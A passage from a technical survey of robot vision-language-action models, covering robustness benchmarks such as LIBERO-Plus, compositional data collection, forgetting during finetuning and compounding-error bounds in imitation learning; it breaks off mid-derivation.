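The larger benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, each of which changes one of seven factors. *DIVA* (2026) describes the official rules: a model trains only on the standard demonstrations, then attempts every variant once. The table gives success rates in percent. OpenVLA-OFT is the version of OpenVLA that Kim and colleagues finetuned to output action values directly. On the standard benchmark, the models in the first three columns score 76.5%, 94.2% and 97.6%.

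| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after training on varied demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 34.8 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
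| All variants | 15.6 | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

New lighting and backgrounds hurt the better models' performance only a little, partly because these models also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which shows mostly the gripper and the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the other camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. A new camera position or starting pose hurt performance far more. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, though some camera variants double the distance to the scene.

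The last column shows results for OpenVLA-OFT finetuned on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions, which deliberately breaks the official rules. Camera variation in the data almost solved the camera problem. Variation in the arm's starting pose helped much less, raising success from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Scores have risen since. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without any varied training data. It scores only 65.7% with a new camera position and 60.8% with a new starting pose, compared with about 94% for changes in lighting and background. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5. Its model reaches 96.2% on new starting poses, so a model trained only on standard demonstrations can handle them, but it scores 60.9% on camera changes and 58.4% on layout changes. Its overall figure needs some caution,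 because the rates *ΔWAM* gives for six of the seven factors would allow a total of at most 83% with the number of variants per factor that *DIVA* lists. *ΔWAM* must therefore weight the factors differently.

LIBERO-Plus has other problems. Ide and colleagues found that its software appends stray text to 84.7% of the instructions, so that a request to put soup in a basket ends with something like "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised the scores of two small models, SmolVLA and a variant of it, by 18 to 52 points depending on the suite, and changed the other eight models' scores by at most 8 points. Published scores for the same model also disagree. Fei and colleagues report a total of 53.6% for π0, while Jia, Yang and colleagues report 68.2% in *GuidedVLA*. That gap is larger than the difference between many competing models, so comparing scores within one paper is safer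 than comparing them across papers.

### Does the instruction change what the model does?

Rewording the instructions hurt the better models less than moving the camera did. Fei and colleagues tested whether this was because the models ignore the instructions. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on the Object suite barely changed. When they asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original item. They conclude that the models mostly ignore language.

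Ide and colleagues found the opposite on LIBERO's Goal suite. They replaced each test scene's original instruction with one for a different task. The models completed the requested task in 76% to 99% of attempts and never completed the original one.

The difference probably lies in the demonstrations. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a model can tell them apart only by reading the instruction. In the Object suite, each arrangement of groceries always came with the same request, so the image alone was enough to predict the expert's action. Behavior cloning trains a model only to predict that action, so ignoring a redundant instruction doesn't increase the training loss. Jia and colleagues call the general problem shortcut learning, in which a model relies on cues, such as background texture, that happen to correlate with the right action.

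*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) trained a policy on data that included every object and every region of the table, but not every pairing of the two. The policy followed instructions 44% of the time for pairings it had trained on and 0% of the time for the rest. It could still make coherent grasping motions, but it went for the wrong object.

### Can a model learn each factor separately?

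Whether models can recombine what they have learned decides how many recordings a varied world requires. Suppose five factors matter, such as the object's position, its texture, the table's texture, the camera position and the clutter, and each can take ten values. Recording every combination takes at least

$$10^5 = 100{,}000$$

demonstrations. If the model can learn each factor separately, though, it only needs to meet each value once, in any combination. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, count the effort as the number of times someone has to change something in the scene. That number is

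$$5 \times 10 = 50$$

and in general it is kN for N factors with k values each, compared with $k^N$ combinations. The 50 counts changes and not demonstrations. A person can record many demonstrations between one change and the next, and the researchers used up to 1,000 in their five-factor simulations.

In those simulations, 20 changes worked nearly as well as recording all 100 combinations when there were two factors of ten values each. With all five factors, success was lower, and only one of the strategies for recording fewer combinations clearly beat picking combinations at random. That strategy changes one factor at a time and keeps the earlier changes in place. A thousand demonstrations of a single combination did poorly, so more demonstrations did not make up for a lack of variety.

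The team had a real robot put a fork in a container. Five factors with four values each make 1,024 combinations, and the team recorded ten demonstrations in each of 16 combinations. They then tested the policy on combinations of two changed factors that were not in the recordings, and it succeeded in 59 of 90 attempts. A policy trained on the same number of demonstrations without variation succeeded in 22, and one trained with variation but without pretraining on BridgeData V2, a public robot dataset, succeeded in 28.

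The robot succeeded in eight of nine attempts with a new fork on a new table surface, but in only two of nine with the fork in a new position and the table at a new height. Position and height both change the motion, and the right motion for both changes together is not simply the sum of the two adjustments. In two kitchens absent from the data, the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts after training on the staircase recordings, compared with 1 of 40 after training on recordings without variation.

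Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, turned this idea into a procedure for collecting data on a real robot. For picking and placing, they sorted objects into four textures and four shapes. They recorded demonstrations for four of the sixteen combinations, trained a model, tested it on all sixteen, and then recorded demonstrations for the combinations where it did worst. They repeated this until the average success rate passed a threshold, then did the same for positions and lighting. They report that the procedure improved performance by more than 45% with one-fifth to one-tenth as many demonstrations as collection without it.

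Xiao and colleagues also describe a case in which recombining factors fails. A lamp to the right of the table that points left lights the object, and so does a lamp to the left that points right. Recombining position and direction gives a lamp on the left that points left, which leaves the object in the dark. Each value appears in the data, but the combination is new. The only way to find out whether a split into factors works is to test it.

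Ordinary finetuned models are much worse at recombining what they learned than these results suggest. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes and found that each pair did more damage than the separate effects would predict. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) compares success on trained tasks with success on tasks that recombine trained parts or introduce new objects. Success fell from 94.0% to 39.0% for π0.5, from 94.6% to 13.0% for GR00T N1.7, and from 97.6% to 14.0% for OpenVLA-OFT.

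The 50-change estimate therefore looks realistic for factors that affect only appearance, if the data collectors vary them deliberately and the model has broad pretraining. Factors that change the motion require somewhere between 50 and 100,000 changes, and nobody has a formula for the number.

### Variety from the web and from other robots

Instead of recording more varied demonstrations, developers can start from a model pretrained on varied web data. In 2023, Google used RT-2 to test whether knowledge from web images and text would carry over to a robot. On tasks like those in the robot's own data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, its predecessor without web-scale pretraining. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1.

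Later that year, the Open X-Embodiment project tested whether training on data from other robots helps. Where participating laboratories had little data, a version of RT-1 trained on the pooled data did 50% better on average than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. RT-2 trained on the pooled data succeeded 76% of the time at skills that appeared only in recordings from a different robot, compared with 27% without the pooled data.

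Neither project could identify which kind of data in a large mixture improves performance, and the models that replaced theirs use bigger mixtures. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a 2026 paper from the Toyota Research Institute, Lin, Arora and colleagues started with 523 hours of recordings on their own robots and added one kind of data at a time. In total, they used about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 50 million image-and-text examples to train 89 policies, which they compared in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts.

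Four kinds of added data helped when lighting, textures or camera settings changed, and also with new tasks and with following instructions:

- ordinary image-and-text data, such as questions about where objects are
- detailed text descriptions of what the robot does in its own recordings
- text descriptions, written by a VLM, of what people do in videos
- recordings from other robots, in this case 1,150 hours selected from Open X-Embodiment

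The best results came mostly from data that paired images with text. Recordings from other robots helped most when the team used them only in a first round of training, before a second round that specialized the model on its own robot. Image-and-text data kept helping in the second round, especially with objects missing from the robot's own data.

Training the model to also predict actions as discrete tokens brought no significant gain, and one such method hurt performance on new tasks. Tokens that a separate model inferred from video helped only when the robot's own data was scarce. Combining all the methods that helped raised the success rate on new simulated tasks to 72.6%, a 36.4% improvement over training on the robot's data alone.

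None of the added data significantly changed success on familiar tasks under familiar conditions. A laboratory that ran only these tests would conclude that web data and other robots' data are useless. The study mainly changed appearance, so it provides less evidence about moved objects. Standard LIBERO scores similarly fail to show the difference between X-VLA and π0.5.

Even a widely pretrained model can do poorly in a setting it has no demonstrations from. The project page of *ARC*, by anonymous researchers, gives results on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, for which the models receive no extra demonstrations. A version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a dataset with 564 scenes, succeeds 28.0% of the time, and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy succeeds 36.8% of the time.

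*ARC* raised these scores to 45.3% and 48.8% without recording new demonstrations. It used software to annotate about 75,000 DROID demonstrations with short explanations of why the next action is appropriate, what it should achieve and what to avoid, and then finetuned the models on the annotated data. On real robots, π0.5's success rate rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. Some of the gain may come from a separate VLM that keeps writing new explanations from the current camera images while the robot works. But if better labels on the same recordings can help this much, some failures in new settings come from what the model failed to learn from its data, not from missing scenes.

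### A moved camera and the vision encoder

The camera results don't show whether a model that fails from a new viewpoint has lost the skill or only fails to recognize the scene. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, provides evidence for the second explanation. The researchers moved the camera and recorded a single demonstration from the new position. They then trained a small correction to π0.5's vision encoder, the part that turns image patches into numbers, and left the part that produces actions unchanged.

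The correction changes each weight matrix W in the encoder to

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has only 32 columns and A only 32 rows. The correction therefore has far fewer adjustable numbers than W itself. After 750 training steps, π0.5 succeeded 90.7% of the time, even when the one demonstration contained awkward grasps. The researchers also tried the method on a real arm with five tasks, including stacking blocks and closing a microwave door, and report consistent success.

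Their explanation has a simple mathematical form. Write z for the encoder's output from the original viewpoint and z′ for its output from the new one. If the action part responds smoothly to its input, then

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z),\,\pi(\cdot\mid z')\big)\;\le\;L\,\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

The left side measures how much the probabilities of the robot's actions change, and the constant L describes how sensitive the action part is. If the correction moves z′ back close to z, the robot must act almost as it did before. A plot of the encoder's outputs fits this account. Outputs from the new viewpoint formed a separate cluster, and the correction moved them next to the original cluster.

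The inequality only limits how far the actions can change, so it doesn't prove on its own that the encoder is at fault. Fixing the encoder was enough to correct the failure, which is stronger evidence. The motor skill must have survived, since nobody retrained it. Lin and colleagues' results also support this explanation, because strengthening the model's understanding of images and text improved its actions under changed conditions.

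The argument applies only when the right action stays the same, as it does with a moved camera, a new lamp or a different tablecloth. If the bowl has moved or the robot has a longer arm, restoring the encoder's old output would send the hand to the old place. Environment shift is therefore at least two problems. The first is mostly perceptual, and a handful of recordings can sometimes fix it. The second requires motions that the demonstrations may not contain.

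### Agents that act through text and screens

Most of this evidence comes from robots. Models that output commands as text don't have to produce exact motions, but they also do worse outside their training conditions. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 17 environments, including mazes, jigsaw puzzles and a simulated robot arm, in which a VLM looks at images and issues commands such as "move" or "rotate". Software can solve each environment and so produce demonstrations automatically.

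The researchers finetuned Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and the newer Qwen3-VL (8 billion) on demonstrations from easy levels only, then tested them on easy and hard levels of seven tasks. A hard level might have a larger maze or more puzzle pieces. On the easy levels, Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 59% of the time and Qwen3-VL 64%. On the hard levels, Qwen3-VL's success rate was nearly double Qwen2.5-VL's, although both had the same demonstrations and training settings.

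This matches the lesson from RT-2 that a model gets much of its ability to cope with new conditions before finetuning. It is also another case where large differences may not show up in scores under familiar conditions. But hard levels can be hard both because they look unfamiliar and because they require more steps, which gives mistakes more time to accumulate. The test therefore mixes environment shift with policy-induced shift.

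The clearest estimate for phones is Li and colleagues' rough forecast that unfamiliar apps take 75 times as many demonstrations as familiar kinds of apps. Developers also keep redesigning apps and websites after the demonstrations are recorded, a problem that a robot in a fixed workplace doesn't have. Recording more demonstrations beforehand can't cover versions that don't exist yet. *DigiRL* (2024), a paper on training phone agents through their own attempts, gives these redesigns as one reason that fixed demonstrations fall short.

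## What does the pretrained model lose during finetuning?

Much of a finetuned model's ability to handle new settings comes from its pretraining, and finetuning can destroy that ability. OpenVLA was finetuned from Prismatic, a VLM that could answer questions about images. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu et al., 2025) tested both models on twelve visual question-answering benchmarks. Prismatic scored 42.5 on one about text in photographs and 54.6 on one about diagrams. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the twelve, including these two. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases abilities that the new data doesn't exercise.

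OpenVLA may still be able to recognize a cup even if it scores zero on a visual question-answering test. Its training rewarded only action tokens, so it may be producing those instead of words. For a robot, it matters more whether the model still follows instructions and keeps the skills it had before finetuning, and finetuning can damage both.

### Why training erases what the demonstrations don't use

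Each training step uses a gradient to adjust the weights so that the policy better predicts the expert's actions. The same weights may help to read an instruction, recognize a mug and steer the arm. Because the cloning loss covers only the recorded steps, an adjustment can improve the predicted actions but damage the model's ability to interpret the word "purple", and training won't correct the damage if no demonstration depends on that word.

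Instruction following is especially vulnerable. When each training scene has only one instruction, as in LIBERO's Object suite, ignoring the instruction doesn't increase the training loss, so a model that followed instructions before finetuning can stop doing so.

Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, finetuned π0.5 for a real two-armed robot on 15 demonstrations of picking up a red cube and 15 of picking up a green one. In one version of the demonstrations, both cubes were on the table, so only the instruction identified the right one. In the other, each scene held a single cube. The first model reached for the correct cube in 100% of test attempts and the second in 65%. The number of demonstrations was the same, so the difference came from whether the model needed the instruction during finetuning.

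*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) points out that behavior cloning includes no examples of actions that are wrong for an instruction. It creates such examples by pairing a recorded action with an instruction from another demonstration, and trains a network on these pairs to score how well actions match instructions. The scores guide the policy's training. When the LIBERO-PRO benchmark changed the task, success on the Goal suite was 46%, compared with 17% for π0.5. The method has other parts, so the mismatched pairs may not explain the whole gain. Success with changed objects fell from 90% to 82%.

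Screen agents can lose abilities in the same way. In the UIShift experiment on phone recordings, supervised finetuning on screenshot pairs that had no instructions made a VLM worse at choosing actions based on instructions.

### Learning to pick and forgetting to place

Before finetuning, π0.5 usually reached for the right object on Garg and colleagues' robot but never grasped one. They suspect that the gripper and overhead camera differed too much from those in the model's pretraining data. Finetuning on the 30 cube demonstrations, 2.2 minutes of recordings in total, largely fixed the grasping. The model trained with both cubes in view picked up the requested cube in 65% of attempts.

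However, this model never succeeded when told to pick something up and place it in a container. Before finetuning, it also scored 0% because it couldn't grasp, but it moved toward the right container in 25% of attempts. After finetuning, that fell to 0%, so the model had lost the placing motion too. The version trained with one cube per scene still moved toward the container in 35% of attempts and completed the task in 10%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so these differences are uncertain.

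Garg and colleagues' simulation gives a cleaner measure of forgetting because the model could do the old tasks before it was finetuned on new ones. They trained π0.5 on ten tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a block, until it succeeded 90.8% of the time on average. They then finetuned it on two block-stacking tasks. It succeeded 93% of the time on the new tasks, but its average on the ten old tasks fell to 16.6%, with six at zero.

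### Adding the old model's own attempts

The usual way to counter forgetting is to mix old training data into the new. Most people who finetune π0.5 don't have its pretraining data, so Garg and colleagues generated substitute data with the model itself. Before finetuning π0.5, they ran it on their robot with pick-and-place instructions and recorded each observation together with the action chunk the model produced. They discarded attempts that never approached the named object or that risked damage. They then finetuned the model on equal parts expert demonstrations and these recordings, called rollouts, using the same loss for both.

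The table gives percentages over 20 attempts on the real robot. For comparison, the last row shows results when people recorded expert demonstrations for the placing tasks as well.

| Training data | Picks up a cube | Picks up a new object | Moves to the right container | Completes pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched π0.5) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Expert pick-ups | 65 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
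| Expert pick-ups and rollouts | 90 | 55 | 90 | 55 |
| Expert demonstrations for all tasks | 95 | 60 | 90 | 65 |

The rollouts helped even though no grasp in them succeeded, because 94% of the grasp attempts targeted the requested object and 89% of the placing attempts went to the right place. The expert pick-ups taught the model to close the gripper properly, and the rollouts preserved the rest of the behavior.

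Training on rollouts also preserved skills that appeared in neither part of the new data. When told to push an object, the model trained on rollouts attempted a push in 82% of cases, according to raters who didn't know which model they were watching. The model trained on expert demonstrations for all tasks attempted a push in 38% and often picked the object up instead.

The situations in the rollouts matter as well as the actions. In another experiment, Garg and colleagues kept the images from expert pick-and-place recordings and replaced the expert's actions with those the untouched model proposed. A policy finetuned on this data never succeeded. The researchers suggest that the expert's positions were unfamiliar to the untouched model, and that its separate proposals didn't fit together into one smooth motion.

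In simulation, ten unfiltered rollouts per task kept average success on the old tasks at 70.6%, compared with 85.6% when the researchers replayed stored expert demonstrations. The rollouts also lowered success at stacking with unfamiliar objects from 57.0% to 44.5%. When the researchers moved the head camera, the model succeeded on the old tasks only 51.6% of the time before finetuning, and finetuning with rollouts preserved 36.0%. The method can preserve only what the old model can roughly do on the new robot, and careless filtering of the rollouts made one policy worse than a policy trained on expert data alone.

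### Freezing the VLM

Another way to prevent damage is to freeze the VLM's weights and train only the action network. Chand and Villa Floran tested this on the full LIBERO datasets with the models from their study of demonstration budgets. Freezing lowered the π models' scores by 23 to 56 points. On the Spatial suite, both fell to about 75%. On Long, π0 fell from 85% to 30% and π0.5 from 98% to 47%. Scores for GR00T N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 changed by at most 6 points, while the original N1 lost 8 to 12.

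The researchers attribute this to pretraining. NVIDIA kept the VLM largely frozen while pretraining the GR00T models, so their action network learned to work from fixed inputs. In the π models, the VLM and the action network changed together, and further learning seems to rely on both. The pattern fits this explanation, but the two families also differ in data, architecture and size, and all the tests ran in simulation. To isolate the cause, someone would have to pretrain the same model both ways, which is very expensive. The tests measured only success on the tasks in the training data, so they don't show how much better a frozen model follows unfamiliar instructions.

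Freezing the VLM doesn't fully prevent forgetting, because the action network can forget too. When Garg and colleagues froze the VLM and its vision encoder while teaching a robot to stack blocks, the robot still forgot most of its old tasks. Its success rate on them was 28.8%, compared with 16.6% when everything was trainable. Freezing also made it much worse at learning to stack, with a success rate of only 38%.

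### Blocking gradients from a new action network

Turning a VLM into a robot model often means attaching an action network with randomly initialized weights. The network's early errors are a poor guide to how the VLM should change, but ordinary training still sends gradients from them back through the VLM. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) found that this slows learning and makes the robot worse at following instructions. For example, π0, a model trained this way, picked up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin.

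Their remedy, developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains the VLM and the action network on the same demonstrations with separate losses. It first compresses each action chunk into a few discrete tokens, and the VLM learns to predict those tokens as it would predict words. The action network learns by flow matching to produce the same chunk as decimals, using the VLM's internal features as input. With θ for the VLM's weights, φ for the action network's and $h_\theta$ for the features, the loss for one example is

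$$-\log p_\theta(\text{tokens of }A\mid o,\ell)\;+\;\big\|\,v_\varphi\big(A^{\tau},\tau,\mathrm{sg}(h_\theta(o,\ell))\big)-(A-\varepsilon)\,\big\|^2$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes the features on unchanged but treats them as constants during backpropagation. The second term therefore updates only φ, and the VLM learns about actions only from the first. At inference, the robot needs only the action network's output, so it avoids the delay of generating tokens one by one.

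In a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new method to reach similar performance. When the task was to put household items in a drawer, in a room absent from training, the new method beat every alternative that Driess and colleagues tried. Letting the gradients through made the robot worse at following instructions there. The gains were smaller elsewhere, such as on the DROID robot setup, where the new method scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. Driess and colleagues say that instruction following remains far from perfect, probably because correlations in the demonstrations still let the model ignore the instructions.

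They also report that a frozen VLM failed completely at folding shirts, since ordinary VLMs are not trained on robot data. A largely frozen VLM can work in GR00T, perhaps partly because more of the model lies outside the VLM. With the VLM frozen, Chand and Villa Floran still had 1.07 to 1.62 billion parameters to train in GR00T N1.5 to N1.7, compared with about 578 million in π0.

Blocking gradients from the action network to the VLM seems to help mainly when the action network is new. When Garg and colleagues finetuned π0.5 on their ten simulated tasks, average success was 40.7% with gradients blocked and 90.8% without blocking. π0.5's action network is already trained, so its gradients carry useful information about what the VLM should change.

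### Mixing in images and text

Co-training mixes image-and-text examples into the robot data, so that forgetting how to read or recognize objects raises the loss. Driess and colleagues include such data in their method, and it mattered most when a mobile robot had to move objects that were absent from its training data. With it, the robot could follow instructions well even without gradient blocking, so the two techniques partly serve the same purpose. Lin and colleagues' large comparison, described earlier, also found that image-and-text data helped under changed conditions.

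Co-training doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities. π0.5 was co-trained during pretraining but scored only 10.0 on the benchmark about text in photographs. Hancock and colleagues don't report a score for the VLM it started from, so we can't tell how much it lost. Yet π0.5 is among the models that best handle moved objects, so visual question-answering scores are an imperfect guide to how well a robot will generalize. Co-training also requires many extra examples, and developers can find a good ratio of robot data to other data only by training several models.

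### Small updates and actions written as text

Low-rank adaptation, the kind of small correction that repaired π0.5's vision encoder after a camera move, limits forgetting by restricting how far the weights can move, but this can also prevent learning. In Garg and colleagues' simulation, success on the old tasks was 28.0% with low-rank updates and 16.6% with full finetuning, while success on the new tasks was 87% with low-rank updates and 93% with full finetuning. In Cowling's ball-sorting experiment, π0.5 learned almost nothing with low-rank updates.

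Hancock and colleagues argue that a VLM needs only small weight updates if the robot data resembles what it already knows. A VLM has read many sentences like "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", but it has never used reserved action tokens to mean movement. Before any finetuning, the VLM Gemma 3 gave much higher probability to the recorded actions written as text than to the same actions written in rarely used tokens.

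In one study, researchers used Google's Gemini to divide each recording from BridgeData V2 into steps and label each step with a subtask, a rough plan such as "move primarily downward and slightly right", and the movements written as numbers in plain text. They then finetuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with low-rank updates. As a control, they trained another copy the same way but replaced the digits with rarely used tokens.

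| Model | Text in photographs | Documents | Charts | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, before finetuning | 68.9 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 78.5 |
| Finetuned, actions as text | 64.9 | 78.4 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Finetuned, actions as rare tokens | 64.2 | 74.6 | 41.8 | 74.1 |

Both finetuned models kept most of their scores, so the small updates were the main reason they forgot little. But only the text version used its retained knowledge well. It succeeded 60% of the time when asked to pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, compared with 30% for the other version. OpenVLA did best on simple pick-ups like those in the training data, helped by its much larger robot dataset.

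Writing out the actions is slow, with a typical cycle taking 6.1 seconds. The robot could move its hand but not rotate it, and a separate Gemini model had to check when each subtask was finished.

These losses may also be reversible without further training. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes restoring a finetuned model's language and vision abilities by merging its parameters with those of the original VLM.

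### Letting the VLM act without finetuning

If finetuning damages a VLM, one alternative is to give it a better way to act on what it already knows. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen-3.8, a 27-billion-parameter VLM with no robot training. Software draws the gripper's axes on the wrist camera image and adds the measured distance to the nearest surface ahead. The VLM replies in text with a direction, a distance in centimeters, a rotation in degrees and a gripper opening. Ordinary geometry software converts the reply into joint movements, and the cycle repeats with a new image.

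On six simple tasks with a real arm, such as picking up a block and closing a laptop, the VLM succeeded 79.4% of the time. π0.5 needed about 30 demonstrations per task to match this, and with 50 it reached 96.7%. When the objects' positions, poses and colors changed, the VLM still succeeded 77.3% of the time, while π0.5 with 50 demonstrations fell to 40.2%. The VLM had the advantage of measured depth and a calibrated camera. Without either the drawn axes or the depth, its success rate was zero, and without time to reason before replying it was 11.7%.

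Before finetuning, the VLM generally failed at harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg. After low-rank finetuning on demonstrations in the same text format, it hung the cup in 43.3% of attempts and folded a T-shirt in 80%. It averaged 75.5% over all twelve tasks, close to the 77.8% of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs discrete tokens. The demonstrations still added skills that the VLM lacked, but it could already act as a policy before finetuning.

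Larger general models can now control robots with no change to their weights. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but did better when supervising a pretrained controller. By November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) was testing them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. Practice left the weights unchanged, so the model lost nothing it had learned in training.

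That same month, general language models held the top two places in the robot-control ranking in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every model with a dedicated robot architecture. In a simulated contest reported by the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻 in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general models beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated policy called Paimon on complex movements such as opening doors and pouring.

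## Why do small errors grow when the model acts on its own?

Policy-induced shift begins when the agent's own mistakes lead it away from the states in the recordings. In mathematical analyses, its growth with task length ranges from none to exponential, depending on the assumptions about the expert, the policy and the physical system.

### From one mistake to many

Supervised learning normally assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that copying an expert breaks this assumption because a policy's actions determine which states it meets next. They showed that errors can therefore compound, and their bound on the policy's shortfall grows with the square of the horizon H.

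Levine and colleagues restate the result by counting mistakes, meaning steps where the policy's action differs from the expert's. The expected number in one attempt is

$$\ell(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\{a_t\neq a_t^{*}\}\right]$$

where $a_t^*$ is what the expert would do in the state at step t. The average runs over the policy's own attempts. Suppose behavior cloning has produced a policy that errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits. The best general guarantee is then

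$$\ell(\pi)\le C+H^2\varepsilon$$

for some constant C. One factor of H is there because the policy can leave the expert's path at any of H steps. The other is there because, once it has left, it can keep making mistakes for the rest of the attempt. Nothing limits its error rate there, since ε describes only the states the expert visits.

Now suppose an expert also labels the states that the agent itself reaches, and the policy errs with probability ε in those. The guarantee improves to

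$$\ell(\pi)\le C+H\varepsilon$$

which is simply the chance of a mistake per step times the number of steps. Levine and colleagues call this the DAgger bound, after a procedure that collects such labels.

Take a task of 50 steps and a policy that errs 1% of the time on the expert's path. It completes a run without any mistake with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 0.605. What happens in the other 39.5% of runs depends on whether the agent recovers. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work out the worst case. The first mistake comes at step t with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and an agent that is lost from then on makes a mistake at each of the H − t + 1 steps that remain. The expected total is

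$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)$$

which comes to about 10.9 for these numbers. If the agent instead returns to the expert's path after every mistake, the expected total is 50 × 0.01, or 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, with the error rate still at 1%.

| Steps in the task | Runs with no mistake | Mistakes if the agent never recovers | Mistakes if it always recovers |
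|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88.6% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 37.2 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 402 | 5 |

Demonstrations in EMMA's household dataset average 12 steps, while a robot that takes 50 commands a second goes through 500 steps in ten seconds. When a task grows from 50 to 100 steps, an agent that recovers from its mistakes makes twice as many, and one that doesn't recover makes more than three times as many.

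In the first bound, ε is the error rate in the expert's states, while in the second it is the error rate in the agent's own states. The agent's states are usually messier and may be harder to learn, so expert labels on them help only if the policy can learn from those labels. The calculation also assumes that ε stays the same as the task gets longer, which is the weak point of the classical argument.

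### What one mistake can cost

Opening the wrong cabinet costs a household agent a step or two. Dropping a glass can end the task. The theory captures this difference with a quantity called recoverability. Write $Q_h^{\pi^*}(x,a)$ for the total reward that follows if an agent in state x takes action a at step h and the expert takes over from there. Recoverability is the largest amount that any single action can lose compared with the expert's choice:

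$$\mu=\max_{x,a,h}\Big(Q_h^{\pi^*}(x,\pi^*(x))-Q_h^{\pi^*}(x,a)\Big)_+$$

A small μ means that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss of reward. Interactive methods such as DAgger have a shortfall of order μH/n after n attempts. If each step can earn up to one point of reward and μ is about 1, the shortfall grows linearly with H. But if one mistake can lose all the remaining reward, μ is as large as H and the shortfall grows quadratically again, even though the model can query the expert.

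Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this worst case occurs in a simple class of problems, those with a finite set of states S. For any learning method, some problem of this kind leaves a shortfall of at least order $|S|H^2/N$ after N demonstrations, even when the learner can query the expert during its own attempts. This is because in a state it has never seen, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor what its own actions would lead to. Plain behavior cloning already matches this rate when the expert always acts the same way in a given state, so querying the expert can't improve the rate in the worst case. If the learner knows exactly how the world responds to each action, the shortfall's growth with H falls by at least a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

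They also found a gap in the classical argument. In the example that Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, behavior cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how much worse than the expert a policy with error rate ε can perform, but it doesn't show that behavior cloning would produce such a policy.

### Why the horizon may not matter

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra closed much of the gap between the two bounds without using data from the agent's own attempts. They analyzed behavior cloning with the log-probability loss, which language models use, and considered whole runs instead of single steps.

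If the policy and a deterministic expert start from the same state and face the same chance events, their runs are identical until the first disagreement. So the probability that the policy ever departs from the expert on its own run equals the probability that it would disagree with the expert somewhere on the expert's run, which can be estimated from the expert's demonstrations alone. In the worked example, both are 39.5%. If the total reward in one attempt lies between 0 and R, the policy's average total reward is at most R times this probability below the expert's. On a task that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy's success rate is therefore at most 39.5 percentage points below the expert's, however many mistakes follow the first one.

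What remains is to show that the probability of any disagreement doesn't grow with H. The log loss is suited to this. The probability that a policy assigns to a whole demonstration is a product over its steps, so adding up the log-probabilities of the steps amounts to fitting the distribution of entire runs. With n demonstrations, the shortfall relative to the expert satisfies

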